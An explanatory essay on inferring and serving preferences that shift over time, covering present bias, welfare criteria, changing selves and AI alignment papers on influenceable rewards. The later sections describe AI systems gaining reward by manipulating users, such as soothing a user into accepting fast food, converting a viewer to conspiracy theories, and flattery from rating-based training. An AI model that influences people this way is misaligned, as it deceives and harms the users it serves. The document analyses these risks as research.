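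Language models raise a similar problem because developers often train them on people's immediate ratings of their answers. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking raters for their judgment after showing them a simulation of what happens if they follow the advice. It proves that raters' comparisons quickly approach those they would make if they could see all the consequences as the simulation gets longer. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, for example, the first 20 steps carry 88% of the total weight. The proof assumes that raters make only random errors, so it doesn't cover raters who change their values between receiving the advice and judging it.

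*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) allows for changes in a person's reward function. It extends the Markov decision process to include a family of reward functions. Rewards are then evaluator-dependent, meaning that the same event can have different values depending on which reward function the person currently has. An AI system's actions can also affect which one the person has next. The paper shows that existing training methods may give the system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways. It doesn't solve the problem of inferring the reward functions from choices.

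### What the priors contribute

When two explanations fit the choices equally well, which is more probable depends on the prior. Suppose an observer knows the gym-goer's original rewards (−1, −16 and 30) and sees her buy a membership and go home. If she is naively present-biased with δ = 1, β must be between 0.07 and 0.53. If every β from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of this behaviour is 0.46.

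Alternatively, she may not discount at all, but unexpectedly come to value the effort at below −30 once she is at the gym. The probability of that depends on the range of values the observer considers possible. The table assumes that every value in the range is equally likely, and that the observer initially considers the two explanations equally likely.

| Possible values of the effort at the gym | Probability that she goes home | Resulting probability that her reward changed |
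|---|---|---|
| 0 to −40 | 0.25 | 35% |
| 0 to −60 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 0 to −120 | 0.75 | 62% |

Her behaviour is the same in every row. If she repeated it a hundred times, with the same β or the same change in reward each time, the probabilities would not change. Richer data can reduce the influence of the prior, but Abbring and colleagues found that β is hard to estimate precisely even when it is identified.

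Priors can still be useful if they come from evidence. An observer could base the range for the effort on what other people say about exercise before and during a workout, and the range for β on experiments with similar people. Evans and colleagues chose uniform priors, which are convenient for a demonstration but aren't based on such evidence.

The choice of model can matter more than any of these numbers. Evans and colleagues assumed that each restaurant's rewards stay the same throughout the walk. Their program therefore assigns zero probability to the possibility that Alice came to value donuts more on the way to the café, however many of her lunches it observes.

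## Whose preferences should count when earlier and later choices disagree?

A helper who can predict all the gym-goer's choices may still not know how to help her. If her β of 0.5 is a bias, exercising is really worth −16 + 30 = 14 to her, and the helper should try to keep her at the gym. But her choices also fit someone who doesn't discount and minds effort twice as much on the day. Exercising is then worth −32 + 30 = −2 to her at the gym, so she seems to have a good reason to go home.

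Even this second description doesn't clearly favour going home. If everything counts double on the day it happens, the benefits will count double when they arrive. Adding up what each day is worth to her on that day gives −32 + 60 = 28, so exercising is worthwhile. To defend going home, the helper has to put her preferences at the gym ahead of her preferences when she would have enjoyed the benefits.

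For the gym-goer whose values changed, the same sum is −31 + 30 = −1. A helper who holds her to her plan may be overriding a genuine change of mind.

### The long-run criterion

Economists who use quasi-hyperbolic discounting often judge welfare by the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a date before the first decision, when the person would weigh all later dates equally. Ericson and Laibson give the usual justification, which is that these long-run preferences persist. Every day before the workout, the gym-goer wants to exercise, and she changes her mind only on the day itself.

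Persistence is less helpful with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1+k), because the person's view keeps shifting as the workout approaches. At the gym, an effort of 16 is worthwhile only if the next day's benefits are above 32. One day ahead the threshold is 24, and ten days ahead it is about 17.5. If the benefits are worth 20, she plans to exercise when the workout is more than three days away but drops the plan before she gets to the gym. A helper who wants to follow her long-run view has to decide how long before the workout to measure her preferences.

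Setting β to 1 can also lead to bad advice if β doesn't reflect a bias. The person discussed earlier chooses as if β were 0.9 because one promise in ten is never kept. A helper who set her β to 1 would make her give up $100 now for a promised $105 that is worth $94.50 on average. Ericson and Laibson call the whole family of such preferences "present-focused" because "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake.

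Existing laws are uncertain evidence about which criterion is right. Compulsory pensions, compulsory schooling and limits on payday loans seem designed to protect people from their own impatience, and voters support them. But these policies may be mistaken. People also recognise present focus more easily in others than in themselves, so voters may support restrictions they think only other people need.

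### Counting only what no choice contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose calling one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold across all the situations whose choices the analyst accepts as a guide to welfare, including choices made at different times, so nobody has to decide whether the earlier or later self is right.

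Suppose that on Monday a person chooses fruit over chocolate for Friday, and on Friday she chooses chocolate. On both days she would take either over a stale biscuit. The rule ranks fruit and chocolate above the biscuit, but doesn't rank them against each other.

Bernheim and Rangel describe an argument for each choice. One is that Monday's choice is free of the temptation that may cause a lapse of self-control. The other is that people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. An analyst who finds one of these arguments convincing can exclude the other day's choice, but the choices themselves are not evidence for either argument.

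Bernheim and Rangel argue against treating chocolate chosen on Friday and chocolate chosen on Monday as different options. Doing so would remove the contradiction between a person's choices, but it would also make those choices useless to a helper. If an option includes who chooses it and when, the person has never accepted or refused "chocolate chosen by the helper."

The rule can't rank options in a circle. If a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, the person could never choose anything from a menu of all three, because a better option would always be available. If the person chose an option from a menu in an accepted situation, the rule also never ranks another option on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this second property ranks fewer pairs of options.

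The disadvantage is that the rule provides no guidance exactly when a person's earlier and later choices conflict. It can also fail to rule out an outcome that nobody would defend. The naive gym-goer buys a membership and goes home, though she could have gone home without paying. If the analyst accepts both decisions as guides to her welfare, he can't use the rule to conclude that she would have been better off keeping the money. To reach that conclusion, he has to exclude her purchase on the grounds that she mispredicted what she would do. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but want analysts to justify them.

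A related criterion, multi-self Pareto, treats the person on each date as a separate individual and allows a change only if it makes none of them worse off. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this criterion agrees with their rule when the person could face every menu under every condition. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody can choose on Friday what to eat the day before.

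### Is there a consistent person underneath?

The long-run criterion treats the preferences that a person would have without her bias as her real ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that reconstructing preferences this way treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In their view, behavioural economists study the shell in detail but only assume that the agent inside it exists and has consistent preferences.

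In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it back. Students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, or whether the students had any true valuation before the experimenters asked.

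Similarly, the fact that people order more unhealthy snacks for the following week when they are hungry doesn't make the apple the rational choice.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, because the price ranks the offers whatever the customer thinks of them. Apples and chocolate bars have no such ranking. A parent may be right to limit a two-year-old's chocolate, but the child really does want it and would enjoy it. Calling an adult's choice of chocolate a mistake lets planners present their own judgement as the adult's.

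The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended reconstructed preferences as a way to measure welfare, but expressed serious reservations about using them to steer people. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply to him, *On the Econ within*, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, which distinguishes procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). On the structural account, an analyst can reconstruct a person's preferences without assuming that the person has a rational agent hidden inside.

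This defence avoids the implausible psychology, but a helper can't decide what to do from coherence alone. The gym-goer's preferences would be coherent if she were always willing to exercise, and also if she stopped wanting to.

### Earlier and later selves

Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters between a person and their future self is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character. These connections usually weaken over the years, so someone who cares a little less about their distant future need not be irrational. But this doesn't justify a β of 0.5, which counts tomorrow's benefits half as much as today's, because the gym-goer will be almost the same person tomorrow.

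Parfit also describes someone who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet. The young person wanted to write poems even if the wish later disappeared. The older person has lost the wish, and it seems odd to say that they still have a reason to write poems.

A helper could ask the gym-goer in advance whether her wish to exercise on Friday depends on still feeling like it then. If it does, going home doesn't go against that wish. If it doesn't, the helper has a reason to hold her to the plan, though the example of Parfit's poet suggests that this reason may be weak if her values really change.

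In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and signs a document that will give it to the peasants. Only his wife can release him, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks when he is older. He regards his ideals as essential to who he is. If he later asks for the land back, she has to choose between the wishes of his younger self and his older self.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise, in which a person chooses by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. The gym-goer whose values changed valued exercising at 14 in advance and at −1 once she was at the gym. With equal weights, the average is 6.5 and she should exercise. She should skip it only if her values at the gym get more than 14/15 of the weight.

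However, the average makes sense only if both selves measure value in the same units. Their choices don't guarantee this, because multiplying all of one self's rewards by 20 doesn't change what that self chooses. If the person at the gym cares 20 times as intensely as assumed, exercising is worth −20 to her and the average becomes −3. Pettigrew's method therefore requires evidence about how strongly each self feels, as well as what each would choose.

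### Three ways to repair two discount rates

The partygoer who plans to study has two rewards with different daily discount factors, 0.7 for the short-term reward and 0.95 for the long-term one. In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, Armstrong considers three ways to make such a person consistent and finds none of them ideal.

Suppose in a normal week friends invite her to a party at the last minute on two evenings. She goes, since on the day a party is worth 2 and studying is worth 1. On the other five evenings she could go to a party only by buying a ticket at least three days ahead, when studying still looks better to her, so she studies.

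One way to make her consistent is to freeze her present weights and apply them to calendar dates from now on. She would accept an invitation for tonight, tomorrow or the day after, because a party still outweighs studying at those distances. After that she would never go to another party, so this repair almost eliminates one of the two things she cares about. Under the frozen weights, a party three weeks from now is worth only about 0.3% as much as an evening's study, and that figure doesn't rise as the day approaches.

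Another repair is to discount both rewards at the same rate. Whether that rate is 0.7 or 0.95, a party is then worth twice as much as studying at every delay, so she buys tickets for the other five evenings and never studies. This keeps both rewards but gives the short-term one far more influence over her long-term plans than before.

Armstrong's third approach starts from the life that the person recognises as her own. The new reward function should lead to about as many parties as before if she thinks of them as a harmless quirk, and slightly fewer if she thinks of them as an indulgence. In this example, the first party of the week could be worth 2, the second 1.5 and any further ones 0.8, with each evening of study still worth 1. She would still go to two parties a week, but could plan ahead and pick the best two.

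The new rewards no longer reflect how much she enjoys a third party in a week, since someone chose the 0.8 to produce the right number of parties. The result also depends on which circumstances count as typical. If she had moved in with friends who gave a party every night, the same method would preserve seven parties a week. The method works best for people who are broadly content with how they live, which someone trying to escape a habit may not be.

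### Platforms that serve too many chips

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host. A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who always refills the bowl could make the guest worse off while trying to please them.

In their model, an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2 share control of a user. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, and the user continues automatically. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 remains interested after each item with probability q. While interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and every item uses up time worth W. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items viewed is

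1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time afterwards when system 1 keeps the user there. The table sets v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
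| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.67 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and fourth rows, the user views four items, but she benefits only in the second. A platform that tracked only the length of visits could not tell these two cases apart. If it kept making its content harder to stop watching, visits would get longer until the user suddenly quit, as in the last row.

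Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that platforms also survey users about their satisfaction and check whether longer visits go with happier users. Platforms can also track how many people visit, since longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign. If many users leave as soon as the platform suggests a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. But platforms shouldn't simply minimise regretted time, because people who never visit regret no time but also get no benefit from the platform.

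Engagement can be a misleading measure of what users value even when they have no inner conflict. Someone may spend an hour watching a series of instructional videos when a five-minute video would have taught them the same thing.

The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences, so it gives no independent reason to side with the long-run self. Satisfaction surveys have a similar limitation. Someone who relaxed with celebrity gossip may say afterwards that she should have watched a lecture, and the model treats this judgement as correct. The model also assumes that users' tastes stay the same, whatever the platform shows them.

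### When the system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* drops that last assumption. In one of its examples, a woman with health problems asks an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, it may best achieve this by soothing her worries about her health, leaving her satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

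In another example, an AI system gains by changing someone's preferences. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who values each further one at 100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he experiences them, it benefits from showing him conspiracy theories from the third step onwards, when the total reaches 100.

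The paper compares eight objectives that such a system could have, and finds a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Accepts any influence that the person later approves of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold people to values they would have outgrown |
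| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed on their values | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
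| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Common training methods resemble some of these. Training recommender systems on clicks is close to optimizing real-time reward. Training language models on people's ratings of finished answers is close to optimizing final reward, which may encourage flattery. The long-run criterion is a kind of privileged reward, since the economist decides in advance that the preferences without β are correct.

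Optimizing a user's initial reward function is not always safe, even though the system gains nothing by making the user easier to please. In the paper's version of Parfit's poet example, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but if he becomes a poet he will hate it. A system that follows his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his new values assign it a reward of −10 per step.

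Making the system plan only a short way ahead helps in some cases and hurts in others. A system that looks two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob. But a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust users will later lose in its recommendations.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, lets the system depart from inaction only if none of the person's possible reward functions ranks the result below inaction. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it does not favor one self over another, but it also counts the preferences of selves who may never exist. For example, the preferences Bob would have as a believer can block a policy even if he never becomes one. When the possible selves disagree strongly, the system can do nothing.

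The paper assumes that we already know all the possible reward functions and how each action changes them. Even then, it finds no objective that works well everywhere. It also notes that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. If Bob were a reluctant piano pupil who comes to love playing, the numbers would be identical, but most of us would approve of the teacher and not of the conspiracy theories. The paper therefore recommends weighing cautious objectives against explicit judgements about which influence is acceptable. It also offers some hope, because people often manage to help each other without a theory of changing selves.

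### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI systems. A system then can't avoid influencing people by first discovering what they really want. Kanwal and Tran would still have it pursue an estimate of the person's wellbeing, but within five limits:

- Inner coherence: the system should not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
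- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a comparison policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

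Together, these limits address problems that each would miss alone. Bob the believer may endorse his conversion afterwards, so reflective endorsement wouldn't prevent it, but bounded influence and epistemic integrity could. Inner coherence alone would also be insufficient, because a system could reduce the gym-goer's inner conflict either by making exercise more pleasant or by persuading her to stop caring about her health.

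Kanwal and Tran don't discuss some consequences of their formula for bounded influence, which adds up the distance between the person's preferences and the comparison at every step. If a music course permanently moves someone's tastes by 1 unit, it uses 1 unit of the allowance every week, or 52 in a year. A fad that moves them by 10 units for a week uses only 10. The limit therefore restricts lasting changes more than brief ones, and lasting changes include most of what we value in education. Their separate limit on speed has a related flaw. It caps the distance from the comparison at each step, so it also rules out large changes that happen slowly.

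Much therefore depends on the comparison policy. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor's influence might be compared with a human tutor's, which would permit the changes that good teaching normally brings. They don't settle which comparison to use, how large each limit should be, or how to measure preferences. They also acknowledge that comparing with no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences are part of the problem, as in addiction. For a smoker who wishes she could quit, staying close to that comparison could mean helping her keep smoking.
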